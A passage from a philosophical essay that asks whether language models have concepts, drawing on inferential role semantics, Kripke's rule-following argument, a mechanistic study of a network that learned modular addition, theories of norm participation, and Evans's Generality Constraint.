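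They also deny that a system needs contact with a thing to have a concept of it. Nobody has encountered a perpetual motion machine, because none could exist, yet people understand the phrase. They know that such a machine would run for ever without fuel and that this would break the laws of physics. This case is a problem for theories on which a concept gets its content from the things that cause it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds *justice*, *prime number* and *quark* as concepts without a direct basis in perception. People write down many of the connections that seem to matter for such concepts, so a model could learn them by reading.

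This view is most persuasive for concepts such as *prime number*. It is less persuasive for *red*, since many people would say that a person who knew all the connections but had never sensed anything was missing something. Opinion on the general question is divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

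Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, goes further and finds it odd to deny that models have at least the inferential part of meaning. Concluding that someone who bought a car has bought a vehicle requires knowing that a car is a vehicle, and he argues that models have learned a broad network of such facts. For him, a system has this part of meaning when its network covers a good share of everyday concepts and people can recognise the connections in it. By this standard, a water clock doesn't understand time because it has far too few connections.

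But Søgaard allows that a database like WikiData could be such a network. A database can store the fact that cars are vehicles without ever drawing a conclusion from it, so his standard seems too low for having a concept. Harman and Block would require the state for cars to lead to the state for vehicles and to affect what the system does next.

### Sharing a concept while disagreeing

If a concept's content is its whole inferential role, it is hard to see how two people could share a concept. Suppose you know that my front door is red and your neighbour doesn't. When you both hear that a hat is the same colour as my door, you can conclude that the hat is red, but your neighbour can't. Your concept of red then has a slightly different role from your neighbour's, and so a different content. You couldn't disagree about whether the hat was red, because each of you would be thinking something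 different. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made this consequence, a form of holism, central to their case against inferential theories.

The obvious remedy is to count only the inferences that are part of the word's meaning, such as the step from "red" to "coloured", and leave out any about my front door. This requires a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and W. V. O. Quine argued in 1951 that there isn't one.

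Another remedy is to say that people's concepts only have to be similar. If your neighbour shares 97 of your hundred inferences about red, that may be enough for conversation. But to count the shared inferences, we must already know that her word "tomato" matches yours, and her inferences about tomatoes may also differ from yours. In practice, we can often start with words on which two people clearly agree and use those to compare the others. Even so, this remedy makes sharing a concept a matter of degree.

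Brandom accepts a good deal of holism. He says concepts must come in packages, though not necessarily in one great big one. His version also offers a reply that the causal version lacks. Two chess players who move a bishop to the same square have made the same move, even if only one of them sees that it loses the queen, because the rules determine what the move allows. Similarly, you and your neighbour can be bound by the same rules for "red" while drawing different conclusions. This reply works only if something other than each speaker's habits settles what the rules are.

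Holism is especially awkward for the causal version when the thinker is a neural network. A training step that teaches a model one fact about my front door changes many weights slightly, which may change how thousands of its states affect each other. Taken strictly, the theory implies the model has new concepts after every step.

Fodor and Lepore also argued that inferential roles don't combine as meanings do. If you believe that brown cows are dangerous, "dangerous" is part of the role of "brown cow" for you, but not part of the role of "brown" or of "cow". But the meaning of the phrase seems to depend only on the meanings of its words and how they fit together. Arai and Tsugawa answer that this objection relies on the distinction between meaning and fact that Quine rejected, because it treats the danger as a fact about cows and not as part of the meaning. They add that a model learns "Bachelors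 are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" from text in the same way, with nothing to mark one of them as true by definition.

They are right that training doesn't label the two kinds of sentence. But this reply makes the first problem worse, since without Quine's line we can't exclude my front door from the meaning of "red". It also doesn't explain how people understand "brown cow" the first time they hear it, before they have any beliefs about brown cows in particular.

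### Connecting roles to things

The small network has a symmetry like that of the four colours on the square. If you swap "red" with "green" and "scarlet" with "emerald", every arrow and the cross stay where they were. The network alone therefore can't determine which word stands for which colour. A larger network would include "blood" and "grass", which would break the symmetry, but only for someone who already knew what those words stood for.

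Adding a few inferences to the wand that lights up at grivey things may not help much. Suppose you read in a guidebook that everything grivey is plonk and that nothing plonk is snerd. You could point the wand at a loudspeaker, see it light up, and conclude that the loudspeaker isn't snerd. You would be responding to the world and drawing a correct inference, yet you would still have no idea what you had found out. An inferentialist can reply that the guidebook connects "grivey" only to other empty words. If you also read there that grivey things give you a shock when they are wet, you would begin to understand.

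Burge's arthritis case raises a further difficulty. The two men's inner states have the same roles, but one man may be right about his thigh while the other is wrong. So roles inside the head don't determine when a thought is true. Millière and Buckner note that Block himself questioned whether conceptual role was content or only helped to determine it.

Two-factor theories hold that a concept's meaning depends on both its role inside the thinker and its connection to the world. We could borrow a causal or social account of the second factor. A theory with only one factor has trouble explaining both the Babylonians' two concepts of Venus, which had different roles but the same reference, and the concepts of Burge's two men, which have the same role but different references.

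A defender still has to explain why the two factors match. Nothing said so far prevents a state from having the inferential role of "red" and a causal connection to dogs. Perception and action may explain the match in people, because someone who braked at every dog and drove through red lights would soon find out that something was wrong.

On such a theory, a language model could acquire meaning fairly easily. It could learn the roles from text and get its references from the community that wrote the text, without perceiving anything. But the printed guide to trees gets its references in the same way, so only the roles could distinguish the model from the guide.

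Søgaard thinks that models' internal networks can supply some reference by themselves. Researchers have matched the vectors for words in two languages closely enough to extract a bilingual dictionary, without first telling the program which words were translations. Søgaard argues that this would have been impossible if models had learned only inferential meaning. He calls this weak reference, because the vectors are matched with another representation and not with the world itself. The argument is doubtful even for weak reference, because similar inferential roles could be enough to pair "rot" in German with "red" in English.

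### An inferentialism without senses

Block's original theory required roles that mediate between what a system senses and what it does, and Millière and Buckner doubt that language models sense or act in any straightforward way. Arai and Tsugawa make a similar point using Brandom's distinction between three grades of inferentialism. On the weak grade, inferential relations are necessary for a concept but may not be enough. On the strong grade, which Brandom accepts, they are enough if they include the perceptions that lead to a claim and the actions that follow from it. On the extreme grade, hyper-inferentialism, relations between claims are enough without perception or action.

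Arai and Tsugawa say that a model trained only on text may fit hyper-inferentialism but doesn't fit the strong grade. They don't think this matters for their argument, since one could extend the argument to models that take images. But it matters a great deal for a concept such as red, because Brandom's theory makes responding to red things part of the concept. A text-only model would therefore lack something Brandom requires, even though his theory may look like the most favourable to language models.

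The case that the model has concepts is stronger for theoretical ones. Brandom allows that the use of some concepts may be purely inferential, and *prime number* is a plausible example. A text-only model also responds directly to one part of its surroundings, the text it receives, so it might have something like an observer's concept of a question mark.

A model that accepts photographs as input can go from a picture of a tomato to "red" and on to "coloured", and a model that controls a robot can then pick the tomato up. Arai and Tsugawa accept that systems with such inputs could fit the strong grade. Someone would still have to show that the model's moves between claims are inferences.

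### Word statistics as a rival explanation

Titus (2024) argues in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* that models like ChatGPT probably lack such understanding. She proposes that any system with understanding must meet the Functioning Criterion, which requires that we can explain what the system does by appealing to the meanings of its states and the relations among those meanings. The meanings don't have to physically cause the system's behavior. Titus accepts that formal properties such as vectors may be all that drives the machine, and asks whether its workings are best explained as tracking meanings or something else.

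She thinks models track the statistics of words. People use words meaningfully, so words with related meanings appear in related places, and a model that reproduces these patterns will produce sensible text. On her view, the model "piggybacks" on what people mean without meaning anything itself. If it outputs "coloured" after "red", it does so because of where people put the two words.

The words "red" and "green" illustrate the difference between the two explanations. They appear in very similar contexts, so an older system such as Word2Vec, which learned its vectors by predicting nearby words, would tend to treat them as similar. But in their inferential roles, each excludes the other. A system that represented only which words appear in similar contexts would have no basis for rejecting "The cup is red all over and green all over".

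However, this doesn't count against richer statistics. A model that takes account of whole passages can learn that people who have called a cup red all over don't go on to call it green. The richer the statistics, the harder it is to say how tracking them differs from tracking which claims rule out which others. Titus answers that these models' training still rewards accurate prediction of text, so the statistical explanation remains more plausible. That is a reason to be careful, but Othello-GPT's training also rewarded only prediction, and the model still came to track the board.

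Søgaard suggests that critics like Titus mean only that models lack reference. This seems too charitable, since Titus's criterion concerns relations among meanings and so applies to inference as much as to reference.

Titus accepts that one kind of evidence could change the verdict. In causal abstraction, researchers propose a series of meaningful steps and test whether parts of the network carry them out. For example, they might propose that a model goes from "scarlet" to "red" and then to "not green". They would find the state that seemed to carry out the middle step, replace it with the corresponding state from a run about an emerald cup, and see whether the answer changed to "not red". Titus calls this approach promising but thinks that one such analysis of the model BERT provided only weak evidence. She also argues that ChatGPT's post-training probably didn't change its workings enough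 to meet her criterion, and that her objections apply to image generators such as DALL-E 2.

### Testing what a model's statements commit it to

Behavioural tests can show whether there is an inferential role to explain, but they can't replace such experiments. Even the small network of inferences around "red" provides several tests.

| Given | Suggested conclusion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
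| The cup is scarlet all over | It is red | Yes |
| The cup is scarlet all over | It is green all over | No |
| The cup is red | It is scarlet | Not settled |
| The cup isn't red | It isn't scarlet | Yes |
| The cup isn't red | It has no colour | Not settled |

The third and fourth rows are the most revealing. We can infer "red" from "scarlet" but not the reverse, and negation reverses the direction, so we can infer "not scarlet" from "not red". A system that merely associated the two words would have no basis for treating these cases differently. It also matters whether a single model gets all five right. If it answered each question correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵).

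Søgaard supports his view by pointing to models that match or outperform people on tests of what follows from a text, while Arai and Tsugawa note that models have continued to have difficulty with such tests. A 2019 experiment by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen illustrates how both could be true. After training on a standard set of inferences, BERT did well on ordinary examples, where a conclusion made up of the same words as the premise usually does follow. But it also tended to accept that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".

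Language models also had trouble with negation. In 2020 Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze reported that BERT and similar models hardly distinguished "Birds can" from "Birds cannot" when filling in the next word, and might offer "fly" for both.

Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested whether language models can reverse facts they have learned in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the child when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time. They also trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts stated in one direction and found that the models couldn't produce them in the other. Yet a model could usually reverse a fact that was in its prompt, so the failure seems to be partly one of recall. People have this difficulty too. Someone who can name the capital of Mongolia may hesitate when asked which country Ulaanbaatar is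 in.

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so we can't infer from these results how a 2026 system would do. But the results show why a fair test has to separate recall from inference. Researchers could put the premise in the prompt, use invented objects, and ask about each consequence in a separate conversation so that the model couldn't match its earlier answers.

Suppose a model passed nearly all such tests but sometimes accepted that a scarlet cup might be green all over. On the causal version, this would be evidence that its state for scarlet had a slightly different role from ours, and perhaps a slightly different content. Brandom would call it a mistake about scarlet only if the model was bound by the rule it had broken.

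## From regular use to correct use

Iron breaks no rule when it fails to rust, and a model that accepts that a scarlet cup is green all over may not be breaking one either, so we need a reason to call its response a mistake. Some philosophers think that no pattern of responses, however rich, can provide that reason, because a concept determines what a system ought to do and a disposition determines only what it will do. Their best-known argument comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke found the argument in Wittgenstein's later work, though he suspected that Wittgenstein wouldn't have approved of his version.

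### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that you should have answered 5 if you wanted to go on using "plus" as you always have. He suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. For example, you said that 7 plus 5 was 12, and 7 quus 5 is also 12. The number 57 is arbitrary. Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can always choose a larger number.

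The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that he doubts only that your word "plus" stood for addition. He grants you a perfect memory of everything you have said and thought, and asks which of those facts made it true that you meant addition. If none did, nothing makes it true that you mean addition now either. The same argument works for "green" and "table", so it seems that nobody means anything by any word.

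You could reply that you learned a general method. To add 68 and 57, you count out 68 marbles, count out another 57, and count the whole heap. But the sceptic can say that by "count" you meant *quount*, which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for any heap made by combining two heaps, one of which has 57 or more marbles. He can reinterpret any further instruction in the same way.

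*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the argument to language models. A model's training text takes the place of your past sums. Testing the model on new examples doesn't answer the sceptic, because it only adds more cases to a finite list.

### What you would have said

The natural reply is that you meant plus because you were disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57, even if nobody had yet asked. Hannah Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, distinguishes three objections that Kripke makes to this. First, our dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you aren't disposed to give their sum. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 115, and if he means whatever function his answers fit, 115 is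 the correct answer for him. Third, even a disposition to give the right answer is only a fact about what you would say, and doesn't explain why you ought to say it.

Defenders of dispositions reply to the first two objections by appealing to ideal conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, although it won't dissolve in water that is already saturated with salt. Likewise, you might be disposed to give the sum, even if carelessness and a short life sometimes prevent you. Kripke doubts that anyone can describe the ideal conditions without assuming what you meant. A person with a much larger brain might add enormous numbers, or might go mad and answer 5 to everything. We can exclude the second case by requiring that the person still answer in line with what they meant by "plus", but what they meant is the fact we were trying to explain.

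Ginsborg adds that ideal conditions don't help with the third objection. When salt fails to dissolve, we don't say it did something it ought not to have done.

Some philosophers think the third objection is too demanding. If "green" means green, then calling a blue car green is false, and perhaps being incorrect is just being false. A theory of meaning then wouldn't have to explain why you ought not to say false things, which would be a matter of ethics or good sense. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the second objection, because we still have to explain why "green" is false of the blue car when the speaker is disposed to apply it to some blue cars in bad light.

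Others think the fact that you mean plus is basic and can't be explained in other terms. Kripke called this move "desperate" because it leaves the state of meaning plus completely mysterious. It also gives us no way to find out whether a machine is in that state.

### Why a program doesn't settle it

These problems also arise for machines, even though a machine's program determines an answer to every sum. Kripke considers somebody who builds an adding machine and says that by "plus" he means whatever function the machine computes. But the machine is a physical object with finite parts, and sooner or later a gear will slip or a wire will melt. When it then prints 5, we say that it has broken down, because we know the designer wanted it to add. Another designer might have wanted a machine whose wires melt at exactly that point, and for him it would be working correctly.

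Pointing to the program doesn't help. If the program is a list of instructions, the sceptic can reinterpret them as he reinterpreted "count". If it is an abstract mathematical object, we need to know why this machine is running that program badly rather than some other program well.

### A network that learned to add

Kripke's machine was imaginary, but researchers have since analysed a real network that learned to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small single-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, on clock arithmetic with 113 hours instead of twelve. On this clock, 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 is one full turn and 17 hours more. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They trained the network on 30 per cent of these, about 3,800, going through them 40,000 times, and kept the rest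 to test it.

The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on sums it had not been trained on. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on those sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

To find out what had changed, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the finished network used. It treats each number as a rotation. A number *a* becomes a turn of *k* × *a*/113 of a full circle, for five different values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The network combines the turns for *a* and *b* by means of the formulas for sines and cosines that schoolchildren learn in trigonometry. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score that is roughly a weighted sum, over the five values of *k*, of

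cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. With a single value of *k*, some wrong answers would score almost as high. An answer that is off by 8, for instance, scores 0.998 when *k* is 14. But it scores −0.99 when *k* is 35, so adding the cosines widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

Several tests support this account. The formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers kept only the parts of the output that the formula uses, the network's loss fell by 70 per cent. When they removed the directions for these five values of *k* from the activity in its middle layer, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability.

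Knowing the method also let them trace how it developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its results on new sums hardly improved, but removing the five values of *k* damaged its answers to the training sums more and more. It must therefore have been relying increasingly on the general method, even for sums it had memorised. From then until about 14,000 passes, it lost the memorised answers. The training included a penalty for large weights, and the general method needed smaller weights than memorising did. Without this penalty or something like it, the network never learned the general method.

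### What the mechanism settles

The early network computed something very like quus. It gave the sum for pairs it had trained on and mostly something else for other pairs, so it did as well on the training sums as the finished network. The researchers could tell the two networks apart by examining their internal workings, without relying on those results. They could also test every possible sum, because this network can't take in a number above 112, so the sceptic's worry about numbers too large to have come up doesn't apply.

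*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes research that named this method the "clock" and found that other networks learned a different one, the "pizza", for the same sums. Networks that use different methods may still compute the same function, just as two children are both adding when one uses her fingers and the other works in columns.

However, we can tell from the mechanism which function a network computes only if we already know what its symbols stand for. For example, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a similar transformer that learned to multiply on the 113-hour clock, and argues that the network turns multiplication into addition, much as people once multiplied by adding logarithms. A four-hour clock shows how this works. If we relabel its hours 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2, 4 and 3, the sum 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 3, which is correct multiplication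 on a five-hour clock, since 8 is 5 + 3. The other sums work too, so the same mechanism adds under one set of labels and multiplies under the other.

Even with the labels fixed, we can't tell from the mechanism which answers are mistakes. Suppose a fault changes some of the weights and the network starts answering 5 to 60 + 70. The researchers could describe exactly how the calculation had changed, but they would call the new answer wrong only because they had set the network the task of adding. On some theories, it would be enough that training selected the network for adding. Likewise, after 1,400 passes, the early network made thousands of mistakes if we judge it as an adder, but almost none if we judge it as a store of 3,800 sums.

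### Longer sums

Nobody has mapped the whole mechanism in this way in a language model, so Barman and colleagues tested what models do when the sums get longer. They gave open-weight models, with up to 70 billion parameters, a written procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked for every step. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right but followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. On 35-digit numbers, its accuracy fell to 39 per cent, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82 per cent on five-digit numbers to zero.

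These were not the strongest models of 2026, and it isn't obvious what the failures mean. A person who does a sum in her head and then botches the written working still means addition by "plus". People also get worse as sums get longer, and their mistakes are one of Kripke's reasons for not identifying what they mean with what they are disposed to say. Another of Barman and colleagues' results supports a better argument. They expect someone who has grasped the rule to get worse gradually, but models that added almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on collapsed on longer sums. This looks like quus, with the longest training sum in place of 57. The result is good evidence about what those models compute, but passing the test wouldn't have answered the sceptic, since this test is finite too.

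### Agreement and commitment

Kripke's own answer is to stop looking for a fact about the individual. We say that a child means plus when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't. If we consider a person without comparing his answers with anyone else's, we can't distinguish his following a rule from his merely thinking he is. Kripke allows that a castaway on a desert island can follow rules, since we can still compare his answers with ours.

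Barman and colleagues argue that this helps speakers more than models. A speaker's community keeps correcting her, but a model in a test is scored only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. They are right about benchmarks, but outside tests, people do object to a chatbot's answers.

Brandom doesn't think agreement is enough, since what a community does is only a larger pattern of responses, and the sceptic can find a quus to fit that as well. He starts from the commitments people undertake when they make claims, and from whether others treat them as entitled to those claims. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) explains the difference between commitment and entitlement with Brandom's examples. If you claim that a figure is rectangular, you are also committed to its having several sides. Seeing a red sunrise may entitle you to predict a storm, but you could lose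 that entitlement if the barometer is rising. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) describes a game in which every player is also a scorekeeper, tracking the other players' commitments and entitlements.

Suppose John, in the tie shop, tells a customer that a tie is green. She can now also hold him to the claim that it matches a green jacket, whether or not he has thought about jackets. If he admits that he has seen the tie only under the electric lights, she will no longer think he is entitled to say it is green, but he remains committed to that claim until he takes it back.

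This explains how a rule can bind someone who breaks it. But a scorekeeper can also make mistakes, so we need to know what makes the score correct. Brandom answers that norms depend on further norms at every level, and that nobody can reduce them to facts about what people do. Someone who wanted to know whether a chatbot was a player would therefore get little help from a description of its behaviour, unless she was already prepared to treat it as one.

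A chatbot does some of what a scorekeeper does. If you mention that you are a vegetarian and later ask for a recipe, it will usually leave out meat, and if you ask for a beef recipe, it may point out that this conflicts with what you said earlier. It is harder to say whether the chatbot is keeping score or only predicting what a scorekeeper would write.

### Two speakers and a shared object

Davidson thinks the standard for correct use comes from a triangle between two speakers and something they both respond to. A child says "table" when she sees a table, and her mother, who also sees it, notices what the child is responding to. The light reaching the child's eyes and the table both cause her to say the word, but the table is the cause she shares with her mother, so the word is about the table. The triangle is also supposed to make error possible. If the child says "table" and her mother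 says "bench", they can't both be right, and the child may come to see that how things look to her can differ from how they are.

Triangles of this sort are common among animals. Two dogs chasing a hare each watch the hare and the other dog, yet few people would say they have the idea of a mistake. Davidson therefore says that the triangle is necessary for thought but not sufficient, and that the two creatures must also communicate in language. This makes the account less useful as an explanation, because using language already involves having concepts.

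A model trained only on text has learned from records of other people responding to shared objects and to each other, but in use it can share some objects with a person. A programmer and a model can respond to the same error message and to each other's proposals about it. A model with a camera can disagree with a person about whether the thing on the desk is a cup. Both cases fit the triangle Davidson describes. He would also want the model to grasp that its view of the cup could be wrong, and the triangle alone doesn't show that it does.

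### Going on in the way that fits

Ginsborg looks for a sense of correctness that doesn't depend on already having a rule. She imagines a child who has learned to count by twos from listening to other people, without any instruction to add two. The child says "42" after "40". If we ask her whether she should have said "43", she may be surprised and insist that 42 comes next, though she can't say what 42 has in common with the earlier numbers. The child takes 42 to be appropriate given what she has said so far, and Ginsborg calls this kind of appropriateness primitive normativity.

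On this view, you meant addition by "plus" because you were disposed to answer 125 and to take that answer as fitting your earlier uses of the word. A trained parrot might be disposed to answer 125 without any sense that the answer was correct.

Ginsborg's suggestion fits young children very well. But someone asked for 68 + 57 could have been disposed to say 5 and felt just as strongly that it fitted. Ginsborg can say that this person meant quus. It is less clear what she should say of a man who always forgets to carry and is quite sure that 115 fits, since most of us would say that he means plus and adds incorrectly.

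Getting a model to output 42 as the next number is easy and shows very little. We would want to know whether the model distinguishes what fits from what is likely. Suppose it reads a transcript of a boy who counts by twos and always skips 30. A good predictor should predict that he will skip it again. If the model gave 32 the highest probability after 28 but also had a state marking 32 as the wrong thing to say there, it would have something like the distinction that Ginsborg's child draws. Researchers could look for such a state with probes and interventions, but they still wouldn't know whether the model had any feeling that 30 was right, if that is what Ginsborg requires.

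### Conforming to norms and taking part in them

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, argues that language models and image captioners only conform to norms. A captioner conforms if it outputs "There is a tiger" for pictures of tigers. People also take part in norms, which means they can cite norms as reasons, ask others for reasons, and dispute whether a norm applies or should be followed. If you take a leopard for a tiger, I can tell you that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots, and you can ask what makes me the authority.

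Schlangen points out how common conversational repair is. One study of several languages found that speakers stop to deal with a problem of hearing or understanding about once every 1.4 minutes. In another, about half of what very young children tried to say led to repair. Sometimes people dispute the norm itself. In 1893 the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists call them fruit.

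Schlangen argues that even a very accurate system would still need repair, because there is no single set of correct answers. There is no final list of which plants are weeds, for example, so a system that had learned everybody's past judgements would still need to be able to argue about the next plant.

He also says that a system can't "suffer the consequences" of a false claim, so the organisation that deploys it has to take responsibility. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) warns that when a model overstates its evidence, readers treat the claim as a sound premise and build on it, and the model never has to answer for the result.

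However, knowing who is responsible for a mistake doesn't tell us whether the machine or person that made it has the relevant concept. A ticket from a machine commits the railway to carrying you to Leeds, though the machine understands nothing. A ticket from a junior clerk also commits the railway, and the clerk may never hear about it if he sells you the wrong one, but he knows perfectly well what a ticket to Leeds is.

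Fenoglio (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Asymmetric Communication*, that a model only produces candidate moves in Brandom's game and people decide whether those moves count as claims, reasons or errors. On his view, only people can judge whether an output is correct, only they are accountable for it, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. He thinks more capable models wouldn't change this, because having a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge and sanction you, and no behaviour could show that a system occupies that position. He leaves open whether future institutions might give an AI system such a position.

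If no behaviour is relevant, the position seems more like citizenship than like understanding. Under Roman law, slaves couldn't bring lawsuits in their own names, but they had as many concepts as their masters. Fenoglio could answer that slaves held each other to account in daily life, whatever their legal status. This is surely true, but then the position depends on how people actually treat each other, which we can observe. He also relies on Kripke's conclusion that no fact about an isolated system determines what it ought to do next, but a chatbot talking to millions of people isn't isolated.

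A defender of the models can reply that they already do much of what Schlangen asks for. If you tell a chatbot that 68 + 57 isn't 115, it will usually check the sum, withdraw its answer and perhaps explain that it forgot to carry. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, other people can also assess whether the model is right. But a trainer can also assess whether a parrot is right, so the defender has to argue that the model's own part in the exchange distinguishes it from the parrot.

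As with deference, apologising isn't enough. It would be more informative to see what else the model withdraws. Suppose it tells you that your train leaves at 9.40 from platform 2, that you should leave home at 9, and that you will arrive in time for lunch. You then show it a timetable on which the train leaves at 10.40. It should change the time for leaving home and reconsider whether you will arrive in time for lunch, but it has no reason to give up platform 2. If you had only said that 9.40 sounded early, it should have kept its answer and explained why. A model that did this reliably, with unfamiliar examples, would be keeping track of how its claims depended on one another and what counted as a reason to give one up. Fenoglio would still say that it had undertaken no commitments, but he would have to explain what it had failed to understand about the train.

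## Using one concept in many thoughts and tasks

You can see that two neighbouring reds on a wall of paint samples are slightly different, but if someone handed you one of them an hour later, you probably couldn't say which it was. Your visual system represented each shade, and could have misrepresented it under a coloured lamp, but it didn't give you a concept of the shade to use in later thoughts. You couldn't wonder on the way home, for example, whether your grandmother's curtains had been exactly that shade. In 1982 Gareth Evans asked whether we really have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart.

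Some philosophers think we don't have a concept for every shade we can see. They say that perception has nonconceptual content, meaning that it can represent things, rightly or wrongly, in ways for which the perceiver has no concept. John McDowell replied that you do have a concept of each shade while you are looking at it, because you can think of the sample as *that* shade. His reply is harder to believe about a bee, which sees colours but presumably doesn't think of anything as being that shade.

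A state can be about red things, and can misrepresent them, without being a concept of red. For example, a tomato-sorting machine might have a state whose function is to track red. But if the state can only open a gate, the machine can't use it to think about fire engines.

### The Generality Constraint

Suppose a child can think that the tomato is red, that the apple is clean and that the cup is heavy.

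| | is red | is clean | is heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tomato | yes | ? | ? |
| The apple | ? | yes | ? |
| The cup | ? | ? | yes |

According to Evans's Generality Constraint, if she uses concepts to think these three thoughts, she can also think the other six, such as that the cup is red. She doesn't have to believe them or ever have a reason to think them. Evans also exempted combinations that make no sense, such as the number seven being clean.

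If the child couldn't think any of the other six thoughts, we would suspect that her thought about the tomato was a single response to red tomatoes, with no part about red. Somebody with concepts of a hundred things and a hundred properties, 200 concepts in all, can think 10,000 thoughts by combining one thing with one property. Without concepts, she would need a separate response for each thought.

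Combining two concepts is different from combining what one associates with them. As Shea points out, people typically think of a pet as something like a cat or a dog, and of a fish as something like a salmon or a trout, but they think of a pet fish as something more like a goldfish. Someone who had never heard of goldfish might picture a trout kept as a pet, but she would still be thinking about pet fish.

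### Combinations that nothing prompts

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp pointed out in 2009 that there are weaker and stronger ways of meeting Evans's condition. An animal might be able to represent a fruit as green and a bug as blue. If it saw a blue fruit, it would represent the fruit as blue, so in a weak sense it can combine its representations of fruit and blue. But it may be unable to do so until a blue fruit appears, or to make use of the result. If it has learned that blue things taste foul but eats the blue fruit anyway, we would hesitate to say that it could think of fruit as blue.

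On the stronger version, a thinker can combine concepts in new ways more or less independently of what is in front of it. You can think about a blue tomato now, although you have probably never seen one. Herrnstein's pigeons provided no evidence of this ability, since they only had to respond to the photograph they were looking at.

Needing a prompt doesn't rule out a language model's having the stronger ability. Human thoughts also have causes, including other people's questions, and a prompt doesn't have to contain the thought it leads to. If you ask a model why a greengrocer might throw away a blue tomato, you have already combined the concepts for it. A better test is to ask it to describe a bowl of fruit in colours that fruit never has, because it then has to produce the combinations itself, although it might still be repeating something from its training data.

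### Abilities and the code behind them

Evans's condition concerns what a thinker can think, not how the thinker's brain or program represents it. Philosophers call this range of related abilities systematicity. A code is compositional if it builds complex representations out of parts that keep their meanings, as English does in "The cup is red." A device with nine lamps, one for each square of the child's grid, could represent all nine possibilities without a compositional code, because no part of any lamp would stand for red.

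Camp requires only the systematic ability, but a compositional code is the obvious explanation for that ability. Somebody could wire up nine lamps by hand, one for each thought, but a thinker with 10,000 separate lamps would need an enormous amount of training. We would also have to explain why it never acquired the lamp for "The cup is red" without the one for "The cup is clean".

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based a famous argument against neural networks on this in 1988. They observed that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". We would expect this if the mind worked like a traditional computer program that manipulates symbols, because such a program uses the same three symbols for both sentences. A neural network isn't built out of such symbols, and nothing in its design guarantees that it can handle the second sentence if it can handle the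 first. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks are poor models of human thought unless they are systematic in this way. They argued that a network that is systematic must be implementing a symbolic program, so it could show how thinking is implemented but nothing new about thinking itself.

The second half of the dilemma was a problem for psychologists who hoped that networks would replace symbols in theories of the mind. It isn't a reason to deny that a network has concepts, since a network that implemented such a program would have symbols it could recombine. The first half, the claim that networks aren't systematic, does matter to whether they have concepts, and researchers can test it.

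### Connecting concepts with other skills

Shea thinks human concepts not only combine with each other but also connect general reasoning with special-purpose systems, such as those for perception, movement and emotion, a feature he calls "plug-and-play". If you wonder whether a piano will fit up the stairs, you may first combine concepts you have never combined before. Then you might picture the movers trying to turn the piano on the landing, which draws on your sense of space and movement. If you imagine it getting stuck, you can go back to deliberating and think about hiring a crane. Shea thinks plug-and-play partly explains how people deal with the frame problem, the difficulty of finding relevant information without checking everything one knows.

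In Shea's view, current chatbots don't think in this hybrid way, and language models lack many of the special-purpose systems that people use for such simulations. But he doesn't conclude that they lack concepts, because he treats "concept" as a theoretical term with several possible definitions. A demanding definition might require everything he finds in human deliberation, including working memory, control of attention and monitoring of one's own thinking. A less demanding one might require only general-purpose combination. Young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals would then have concepts, but not all the powers that concepts give human adults.

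Shea prefers to say which features he has in mind and what they explain. He allows that free recombination might turn out not to be essential. He starts with the representations people use in deliberation, and if these turned out not to recombine freely, he would say he had been wrong about concepts.

Shea's encyclopedia entry describes patients who can no longer make certain movements, and have lost the brain activity that goes with them, but can still name a hammer in a picture and say what it is for. Simulating the movement of hammering may therefore be typical of people who have the concept of a hammer but not essential to having it. These cases don't show that someone could lose every special-purpose system and keep her concepts. But I think being unable to imagine swinging a hammer isn't enough to disqualify a model from having the concept, whereas being unable to recombine what it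 has learned would be much more serious.

### New sentences from familiar parts

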